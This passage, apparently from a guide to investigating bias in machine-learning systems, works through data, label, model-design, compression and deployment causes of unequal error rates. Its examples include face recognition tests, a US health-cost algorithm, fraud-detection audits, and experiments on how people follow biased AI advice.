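Experts can sometimes estimate outcomes that nobody observed. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, so nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgements of what would have happened to these patients if life support had continued, and argues that tests on observed outcomes alone are not enough. These judgements are still opinions, and may repeat the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw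 treatment.

One way to check labels is to compare them with an independent outcome, ideally one that other people recorded for another purpose, such as a laboratory result or a court ruling. If the labels are equally accurate in both groups, the outcome should confirm them about equally often in each.

The Dutch student-finance agency DUO lost one in four court cases over alleged misuse of grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Anyone who trained a model on DUO's findings would have used some labels that courts later rejected. But the courts heard only from students who challenged the agency. In a survey, 32 lawyers reported 376 such cases, 367 of which involved students with a migrant background. The remaining nine are too few to show whether DUO's findings were more accurate for students without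 a migrant background.

This test requires linking records across organisations and often waiting months or years for an outcome. It also fails if the outcome has the same bias as the label. Comparing police suspicions with arrests, for example, would reveal little about bias in policing.

The organisation draws a **random audit sample** from the whole population, including people it would normally ignore, and investigates everyone in the sample equally thoroughly. This is the most direct remedy for selective labels, because the auditor knows exactly how each person was chosen.

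The check requires a large sample when the outcome is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fraud rates of 5% and 10%, the insurer would need to investigate about 435 claims from each group. The investigations would delay payments to about 800 honest customers. For the same check, a bank would have to make loans it expects to lose money on, and a court would have to release people it considers dangerous.

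Random sampling corrects bias only in the choice of whom to investigate. If investigators judge the same evidence more harshly in group B, the new labels will still be biased, so the insurer should combine random selection with blind review.

DWP trained its Universal Credit model on the outcomes of past requests for advances. Staff also review a randomly selected control group, and the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud as this random selection. Splitting the control group by nationality or age could help show whether the model's unequal referral rates reflect real differences in fraud, but DWP's fairness assessment does not include this breakdown.

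After the findings about DUO, the Dutch government replaced the agency's risk profiles with a random sample in which every student has the same chance of being checked, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. A Dutch state commission has since recommended replacing data-driven profiling in general with random sampling without prior filtering, or with checks on everyone, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

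### What tests of face recognition have found

Many people attribute errors in face recognition to unbalanced training data. They often cite *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Those products classified faces by gender, which is a different task from face recognition, where a system judges whether two photographs show the same person. The study also had no access to the companies' training data, so its evidence for the gap is stronger than its evidence for the cause. Microsoft's product soon made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, and the Federation of American Scientists credits the improvement to more balanced data.

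NIST tests face recognition itself. To measure false positives, it counts how often an algorithm wrongly matches portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets one threshold for each algorithm, which gives about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall (NIST's *FRTE Demographics*).

The rates for particular groups can be very different from that average. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives one algorithm's false match rate as about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. These two groups are extremes, and they differ in sex, age and birthplace. Among men aged 20 to 35, the same algorithm's rate was about 15 times higher for those born in Ghana than for those born in Poland, according to figures in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist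 (Grother, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists averaged results for the ten best-performing systems, using NIST data from March 2025:

| Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | About 23 |
| Women to men | About 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20–35 | About 2.9 |

Differences in false negatives, where the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, are much smaller. NIST found a similar pattern in 2019, when false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3.

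These ratios have weaknesses. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and cameras and lighting may differ between countries. Some of its labels may also be wrong. If a visa photograph is filed under the wrong name, a correct match counts as a false positive, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company sees racial differences of about 1.5 times. That is much lower than the NIST ratios, but he has a commercial interest in the answer.

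NIST gives two reasons for the uneven false positives. Developers did not train the algorithms on diverse data, which is data bias, and did not train them to equalise false positive rates, which is model bias. There is some evidence for data bias. In 2019, some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the gap in false positive rates between Asian and Caucasian faces that was common in algorithms from elsewhere. NIST suggested that training data might be the reason but had not tested this. It can't look inside the algorithms it evaluates, so it can't check what data developers used.

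### Whether balanced data closes the gap

Recent experiments suggest that balancing the training data can narrow the gap in error rates between groups, but sometimes lowers overall accuracy. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports on a model trained on a demographically balanced set of computer-generated faces. Its average ratio of miss rates between racial groups was 1.097, where 1 means parity. Models trained on two other datasets had ratios of 1.531 and 1.280. But the balanced model was less accurate overall.

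The datasets differed in more than demographic balance, so balance may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment also compared misses at a fixed overall false positive rate, but the largest gaps in NIST's tests are in false positives.

However, the Federation of American Scientists describes face recognition experiments in which balanced training data did not produce equal performance between men and women or between races, and some in which skewed data gave smaller gaps and better results. Hairstyles, beards and lighting can make some faces harder to recognise, however many such faces are in the training set.

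Part of the difficulty may be that a count by race is a crude measure of balance. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that some photographs of a group are more useful than others for teaching a model to tell members of that group apart, so equal numbers from each group may not give the fairest result. It proposes balancing the data on a continuous scale instead of by separate ethnic categories.

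Companies have reduced the differences in some commercial systems. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions from eight companies and found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their false positive ratios by region, sex and age. SenseTime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. Since vendors rarely disclose their training data, outsiders cannot tell whether the improvements came from better data or from changes to the models.

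## Checking model development and telling a model cause from a data cause

Two teams can build models from the same records and get very different gaps between groups. To find out whether development is part of the cause, an investigator keeps the data fixed, changes one of the developers' choices and measures the gap again. The investigator should test the choice of target first, because most tests of a model compare its predictions with the target and so can't reveal that the target was wrong.

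### Predicting cost when the aim was to find need

Many US health systems run programmes that give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

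The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders rarely see. They also had later medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

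At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for this difference, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

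A simulation showed what the gap meant for patients. If a white patient above the automatic cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, the Black patient took the place, and this was repeated until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, so this increase does not measure the effect of a better target.

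In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the target by training three new models on the same patients and features, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients' share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
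| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Since the data stayed the same, the choice of target accounts for the difference between 14.1% and 26.7%. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

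The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as changing the data that developers feed to the algorithm, specifically the labels. But the bias had a model cause, because the health system already held the diagnoses and nobody had to collect new data. People with equal scores had equal costs but unequal health, which was the sign of this cause. An investigator can look for the same pattern in other systems by taking people with equal scores and comparing them on an independent measure of what the system is supposed to find.

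### Features that stand in for group membership

Developers often leave group membership out of a model and assume that it will then treat the groups alike, even though other features can carry the same information. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* gives the example of postcode, income and ethnicity, which are highly correlated in the United States. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes a case that developers had not anticipated, in which researchers found that models could identify patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy.

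Some developers include group membership in a model on purpose. The survey *AI-driven healthcare* describes a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. Its correction factors for race lowered the estimates for African American and Hispanic women without robust scientific justification, and discouraged them from attempting a vaginal birth.

One test is to train a second model to predict group membership from the features. If it succeeds, the features contain information about group membership, although the main model may not be using that information. The next step is to retrain the main model without the suspect features and measure the gap between groups again.

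Dropping features from a model can either widen or narrow the gap between groups. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their software could not determine from the data whether gender influenced occupation or the reverse, so they generated artificial datasets for both possibilities. In the first case, dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 0.15, while dropping education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 0.13. In the second, dropping features narrowed the gap every time. Real data could resemble either, so a developer can't tell in advance whether removing a feature will widen or narrow the gap.

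### One model and one average for everybody

Most training methods minimize the average error, so errors in a large group count for more than errors in a small one. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a medical review, describes model bias as selecting models that best represent the majority.

Suppose 90% of an insurer's claims come from group A and 10% from group B, and its developers have two candidate models:

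| | Error in group A | Error in group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8% | 30% | 10.2% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 15% | 10.5% |

Training that minimises average error will select model 1, which makes twice as many errors on group B's claims, because its overall accuracy is 0.3 points higher. On a test of 2,000 claims, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. For practical purposes the models are equally accurate, but one has a gap of 22 points and the other a gap of 5. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy won't notice that the model with the smaller gap was a reasonable alternative.

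The three retrained health models are close to a real example, though not a pure one, because their targets differed. Each model also predicted the others' targets reasonably well, but the Black share of their highest-risk patients varied almost twofold. Monjezi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which certain training settings for decision trees and random forests, two common types of model, consistently introduced unfairness. An investigator should therefore ask to see the candidate models the developers rejected. If one was about as accurate as the deployed model and had a smaller gap, the developers' choice is part of the cause of the unfairness.

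A single model can also perform worse when the same fact means different things in different groups, as an amended claim can for the insurer. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found in preliminary tests that training a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups. Each model had fewer cases to learn from and could not use the other group's records, even where the two groups were alike. A compromise is to train one model on everybody and include group membership as an input, so that the model can learn from all the records and still treat the same fact differently in each group.

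### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model so that it costs less to run. One method is pruning, which removes the model's smallest weights. The lost capacity tends to increase errors most on rare cases, and the overall error rate can hide this. If a group makes up a tenth of all cases and its error rate doubles from 8% to 16%, while everyone else's stays at 5%, the overall error rate rises only from 5.3% to 6.1%.

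*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) tested the effects of compression on a model that judged whether people had blond hair, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Photographs with rare attributes were over-represented among those that compression affected. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used the same collection, and trained its models for a relatively long time because this gave both higher accuracy and lower measured bias. Both studies tested image classifiers, so their results are limited evidence of how large these effects are in other kinds of model.

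Compression is one of the easier causes to confirm. The investigator runs the full and compressed models on the same test cases and compares the gaps between groups. If the compressed model's gap is wider, compression widened it, since no data changed.

### The dispute over whether bias is "a data problem"

Practitioners mostly blame unfairness on the data. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) analysed 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic documents about fairness in AI. It found biased or unrepresentative data given as a cause of unfairness in 112 passages from 36 documents, and the design of the algorithm or model given as a cause in 48 passages from 26 documents.

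These counts measure what people write about, which may differ from what causes most unfairness. Data problems are easier to explain, and outsiders rarely see how a company built its model. Oddly, when the documents discussed how to manage fairness, the commonest subject was model training and techniques for reducing bias, with 55 passages, compared with 30 on collecting and preparing data. (Some of those 55 were about resampling or reweighting the data, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.)

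The best-known argument against the view that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset is Sara Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021). Hooker argues that a model can amplify that bias, and that some designs do so more than others. Correcting the data is expensive, and developers must know in advance which characteristics matter and have complete labels for those characteristics and everything that stands in for them. Changing the design may be easier. Hooker's examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any individual in the data. Either can affect accuracy for groups with few records.

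Hooker is right that models can add to a gap, since the gap changed in the target and compression experiments even though the data were held fixed. But the data can still contribute. A pruned model that fails on rare faces might have handled them if the training set had contained more of them, or if nobody had pruned the model. Both the data and the pruning are causes, and part of the dispute is about which is easier to change.

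Investigators can also hold the model design fixed and vary the data. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, did this with Affectnet, a set of 291,651 photographs labelled by facial expression. They trained the same network design ten times on each of several versions of the dataset, including some balanced by race or gender, some with only one gender, and smaller samples with the original mix. They measured imbalance in the data separately from unequal performance in the trained models. Counting the photographs by gender would have missed one imbalance, because the overall split was almost even but 72% of the faces labelled "angry" were of one gender.

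Other critics think the argument is too narrow. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, want researchers to examine the power relations behind datasets, including historical inequities and the working conditions of the people who produce them. *Bias in the Machine?* builds on Hooker's argument and adds that statistical corrections alone cannot make a system fair. These objections bear on whether an organisation should build a system at all, but they don't help a developer with a nine-point gap decide whether to spend the budget on more data or a better model.

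### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues designed their method for that decision. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population, and training the same type of model on each. For any particular kind of case, define three predictions:

- y* is the best possible prediction from the recorded features.
- ỹ, the main prediction, is the one that most of the models give (or their average, if they predict a number).
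- ŷ is the prediction of one of the models.

For yes-or-no predictions, the noise N is how often the true outcome differs from y*. The bias B is 1 if ỹ differs from y* and 0 otherwise. The variance V is how often ŷ differs from ỹ. B is much narrower than model bias because it covers only a model's consistent failure to make the best use of its features.

If the model predicts a number and the measure is squared error, a group's average error is simply the sum of its average noise, bias and variance. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then:

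gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions the three terms still add up, but the noise and variance need weights. For one kind of case:

error = (2q − 1) × N + B ± V

where q is the share of models that give the best prediction. The sign is plus if the main prediction is the best one and minus if it isn't.

Suppose 10% of claims of a certain kind are fraudulent, so the best prediction is "honest" and N is 0.1. If 80% of the models predict "honest", then B is 0, V is 0.2 and the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.26. Counting the errors directly gives the same answer (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If only 20% of the models predict "honest", the main prediction is wrong, so B is 1 and the error is −0.6 × 0.1 + 1 − 0.2, or 0.74. Variance now lowers the error, because the models that disagree with the majority give the better answer.

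| If the groups differ in | Likely causes | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few cases from one group, or more varied cases, with a very flexible model | More cases of the same kind |
| Bias | A model that cannot fit both groups well | A different type of model |
| Noise | Unrecorded facts, inconsistent labels, chance | Measuring more about each case |

The rows match the data and model layers only roughly. A simpler model can also reduce variance, so a variance gap isn't purely a data cause. Noise is a data cause if nobody recorded the relevant fact, but a model cause if the developers had it and left it out. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the same decomposition for image classifiers and describes noise as the error from disagreement between labels.

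Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have a zero gap unless it gets more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. So with the same features, a model can close the gap only by making avoidable errors.

The method assumes that the test cases and any additional data come from the same population as the training data. It also takes the labels and the target as given, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude biased labels. If investigators had wrongly recorded many of group B's honest claims as fraud, a model that reproduced their mistakes would count as accurate. The checks on labels and target therefore have to come before the decomposition.

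Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on random resamples of their data. Noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many features, and any estimate of noise depends on further assumptions. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing two models on the same data, so that the noise cancels and any difference comes from bias or variance. The noise cancels exactly for squared error, but for yes-or-no predictions its weight in their formula depends on the model, so some of it can remain.

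### A worked example with learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. Chen and colleagues assume that, with enough data, each group's curve follows the formula:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the level that it approaches. More data of the same kind can remove the first part. The limit, δ, combines noise with whatever bias would remain after unlimited data.

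Suppose the insurer trains a model on 4,000 claims and finds error rates of 0.20 in group B and 0.11 in group A. Its developers retrain the model many times on random subsets of various sizes, keeping the mix of groups the same, and fit a curve to each group's average error. Both curves have a β of 0.5, so quadrupling the data halves the distance between each group's error and its limit.

| Training cases | Error in group B | Error in group A | Gap |
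|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 16,000 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

More data would close 0.04 of the 0.09 gap at 4,000 cases, but slowly. Collecting another 12,000 claims would close only 0.02.

The other 0.05 could be bias or noise. To find out, the developers try a model that can fit more complicated patterns and plot its learning curves in the same way. Group B's limit falls from 0.15 to 0.12, while group A's stays at 0.10. So 0.03 of the gap arose because the original model was too simple for group B's claims. The remaining 0.02 may come from missing features, faulty labels or irreducible noise, meaning outcomes nobody could have predicted.

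These figures are uncertain because the limits are extrapolations. Chen and colleagues warn that such limits are hard to estimate, because the falling part of the curve tends to dominate at practical sample sizes. An even better model might lower either limit again, which would change the 0.03 and the 0.02. The richer model may also do worse than the simple one at 4,000 cases, since flexible models usually need more data. The insurer would then have to collect more claims before the richer model was useful.

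### What the method found in real data

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three prediction tasks. To predict income, they used the same census data as Monjezi and colleagues, with 32,561 people. Their model missed 44.8% of the women who earned over $50,000 and 38.8% of the men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men.

The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04, compared with 0.06 in the full dataset. The gap in false positive rates, however, would stay at about 0.08. Collecting more records of the same kind would therefore reduce the gap in false negative rates but not the gap in false positive rates. One estimate of noise was 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women, so men's incomes may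 be harder to predict from these features.

The researchers then searched for groups in which the gap between women and men was especially large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. The researchers suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which would give the model information that more records alone would not.

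The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, although similar shares of them died (10.9% and 10.3%). So neither a group's size nor its death rate was enough to explain its error rate. Some of the gaps shrank with more training data. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, so an obvious next step is to collect data on more cancer patients or more facts about each one.

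In the third task, predicting book ratings from review text, the squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. The learning curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate this gap.

### Newer methods

*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) separates direct from indirect unfairness in linear models, which add up weighted features. It identifies four sources of unfairness, including one that earlier work had overlooked. The model's predictions can be less certain for one group than for another, and making the groups' average predictions equal does not correct this. The mathematics assumes that the data follow bell-shaped distributions, but the method also performed well on real data.

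*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique that psychologists use to check whether exam questions are fair. It searches for groups in which a model does badly, and can use continuous features such as age without anyone choosing age bands. The software sorts the test cases from youngest to oldest, subtracts the average error from each prediction error (the prediction minus the true value), and keeps a running total of the results. The total stays near zero if errors are unrelated to age, but if predictions are too low for young people and too high for older ones, it drifts far below zero before returning.

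The test statistic is the running total's largest distance from zero, divided by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of cases. A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose there are 400 people, the errors average −0.1 for the younger half and +0.1 for the older half, and σ is 0.5. The running total reaches −20 at the midpoint, so the test statistic is 20/(0.5 × √400) = 2, and the model has a systematic bias by age.

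A second test applies the same procedure to the squared errors, after removing any shift in the average, and shows where the errors are more widely spread. Debelak gives the example of essay-marking software, which might consistently mark non-native speakers too low (bias) or mark some of them accurately and others arbitrarily (variance).

Debelak uses "variance" to mean the spread of one model's errors across different people, whereas Chen and colleagues use it to mean the disagreement between models trained on different samples. A wide spread of errors for non-native speakers could therefore come from too few of their essays in the training data, or from human markers who disagreed about those essays. FairTree can find the group with the wide spread, but telling these causes apart requires a learning curve or a second round of marking.

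## Checking the system in use

A model can pass every check on its data and development and still become unfair after launch. The population it is used on may change, or the organisation may put it to a new use or alter a setting. Staff may follow its recommendations more readily for one group than for another. Its outputs may also affect the data that people later use to evaluate or retrain it.

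The investigator first needs to find out when the gap opened. If it existed at launch, the cause is probably the data or the model. If it appeared later, the investigator can compare the date with a record of changes, such as new software, new guidance for staff or a new kind of customer.

### Changed people and changed conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was developed on and those it is used on. It can happen suddenly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early in the coronavirus pandemic, patients' symptoms changed so much that a model for detecting sepsis produced 43% more alerts, and its operators temporarily switched it off.

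Their own study followed slower changes. They trained three models on 2013 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on almost 1.6 million further operations. The pneumonia model's false positive rate rose for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients, so the gap grew. The accuracy gap between men and women, which had favoured women from the start, widened in all three models.

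Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model on the same operations. Software updated this version whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients. Updating returned the accuracy gap between men and women almost to its original size in the readmission model, limited its growth in the mortality model, and did not change it in the pneumonia model. Updating also improved the pneumonia predictions for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

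The gap between men and women in the pneumonia model narrowed because its predicted risks became less accurate for men and stayed about as accurate for women. Updating the model then corrected the predictions for men, who made up 91% of the cases, and the gap widened again. Anyone monitoring a gap should therefore also look at each group's own figures.

The kind of shift affects which fairness measures change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines the case in which only the rate of the outcome within a group changes. It proves that some fairness criteria still hold exactly in this case, while others can change even though the model is unchanged.

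For example, the insurer's system flagged 22.5% of group B's honest claims and missed 40% of the fraudulent ones. Suppose fraud in group B falls from 20% of claims to 10%, and both kinds of claim look just as they did before. The system's error rates stay the same, but out of 1,000 claims it now correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags about 203, so the false discovery rate rises from 60% to 77%. If a group's false discovery rate changes but its error rates don't, the likely explanation is a change in the rate of fraud. If the error rates change too, either the claims themselves look different or somebody has changed the system.

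### A purpose the tests did not cover

Vakali and Tantalaki note in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) that deployment bias, the mismatch between a model's purpose and its use, often arises when developers build and test a system as if it worked alone. In practice, someone reads the output and may trust it too much.

Suppose the insurer starts using its fraud scores to set renewal prices. Previously, an honest customer with a fairly high score was unaffected as long as the score stayed below the threshold. Now every increase in the score raises the customer's price, so if honest customers in group B have higher average scores, they pay more. The old audit compared false positive rates at one threshold, so it did not measure this harm.

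A child-protection tool in Colorado shows how a deployer can limit such misuse. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a model that scores each child reported to the authorities from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years, and it depends mostly on the family's history with the agency. The model does not use any information about the new allegation, so a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse might score low, even though state law would require an investigation.

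The agency therefore trained its staff with such examples. It showed the score only at the meeting where a team decides whether to investigate, and the investigators who later visited the family had no access to it.

To check whether the system's purpose has changed, an investigator lists every decision that its output now influences. For each decision, the investigator identifies the people it affects and the outcome that would show it was right, then compares these with what the developers tested. Access logs help because they may show that departments nobody had mentioned are opening the scores.

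### A changed threshold

A deployer can change a disparity by moving the threshold, without changing the model. Suppose the system flags everyone whose score is above the threshold. Innocent people's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the average is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Difference | Ratio |
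|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.49 points | 4.6 |

If the operator raises the threshold from 2 to 3, the difference shrinks by almost nine-tenths, but the ratio grows from about 3 to nearly 5. Both figures are correct, so the operator can cite the difference to claim that the system is much less biased, and a critic can cite the ratio to claim that it is more biased.

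The ratio grows because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from its centre, and any threshold is further from group A's centre. If the groups are the same size, group B has e^(0.5t − 0.125) innocent people at a score of t for each one in group A. That is 2.4 at a score of 2 and 4.0 at a score of 3.

For the people affected, the difference between the groups' rates is usually the better guide to total harm. With 100,000 innocent people in each group, the higher threshold cuts the extra wrong flags in group B from about 4,400 to about 490, and no innocent person is worse off. But group B's share of all wrong flags rises from 75% to 82%, which staff may notice and misread as a fact about group B. The large ratio is also a sign that the scores are still unequal and that the bigger difference will return if somebody lowers the threshold. Auditors should publish both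 groups' rates so that readers can work out either measure.

The higher threshold also lets more guilty people escape, which the table doesn't show. If guilty people's scores average 3 in both groups, with the same spread, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 increases the share who escape from 16% to 50%.

A deployer can also change what staff are supposed to do with a score. In 2011, Kentucky's courts used a points system to rate defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and judges saw only the category. That June, a new state law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

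Before the law, 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those cases. After the law, release without money bail became 50% more common for defendants just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk, but did not change for those just above it. The points system had stayed the same, so an audit of the scores would have missed this effect. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

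### Uneven reliance and overrides

Kentucky judges were more likely to override the tool's moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black, according to a 2019 study reported by The Intercept (2020). The law professor Megan Stevenson found that more than half of the early benefits of the state's reform had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges returned to their old habits. A test in the first few months after launch can therefore be misleading.

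*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an early laboratory study in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's advice. Those with advice were more accurate than those without, though less accurate than the algorithm. The advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race when defendants were high-risk.

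More recent experiments have tested what people do when the advice itself is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white, two were from one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. A participant who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two candidates from one racial group and only one from the other.

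The first task came without advice. In the others, participants saw simulated AI recommendations that were either neutral or biased to varying degrees. These are the estimated results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
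| Moderately biased towards the other group | 25% |
| The other group only | 9% |

The moderate bias towards white candidates matched the preferences the researchers had measured in real language models, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only the other group. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening task seemed to shift choices against racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

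In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and paid them according to how well their choices turned out. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. A third of the participants worked alone, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had. Participants had little to lose by following the AI, since the candidates were equally good and nobody was really hiring.

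These professionals followed the advice much less closely. They chose the first applicant of a pair only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two points higher. But the advice still changed the direction of the bias. Participants working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although they knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

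The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The contrast with the résumé experiment suggests that how much people rely on AI depends heavily on the task. Visible differences between applicants, and money at stake, may have given the professionals more reason to use their own judgement.

Advice can change which errors people make without changing how many they make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment with 290 people, comparing a design that recommended an answer with one that helped people examine hypotheses. Performance was the same, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence before reaching a judgement, and their errors were distributed differently. Experts were just as susceptible as novices.

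Suppose a reviewer judges 100 honest and 100 fraudulent claims, wrongly penalises 20 honest customers and misses 20 frauds. With an AI's recommendations, the reviewer wrongly penalises 30 honest customers and misses 10 frauds. Accuracy is 80% both times, but 10 more honest customers are penalised. If the AI recommends investigation more often for group B, most of those 10 could come from that group.

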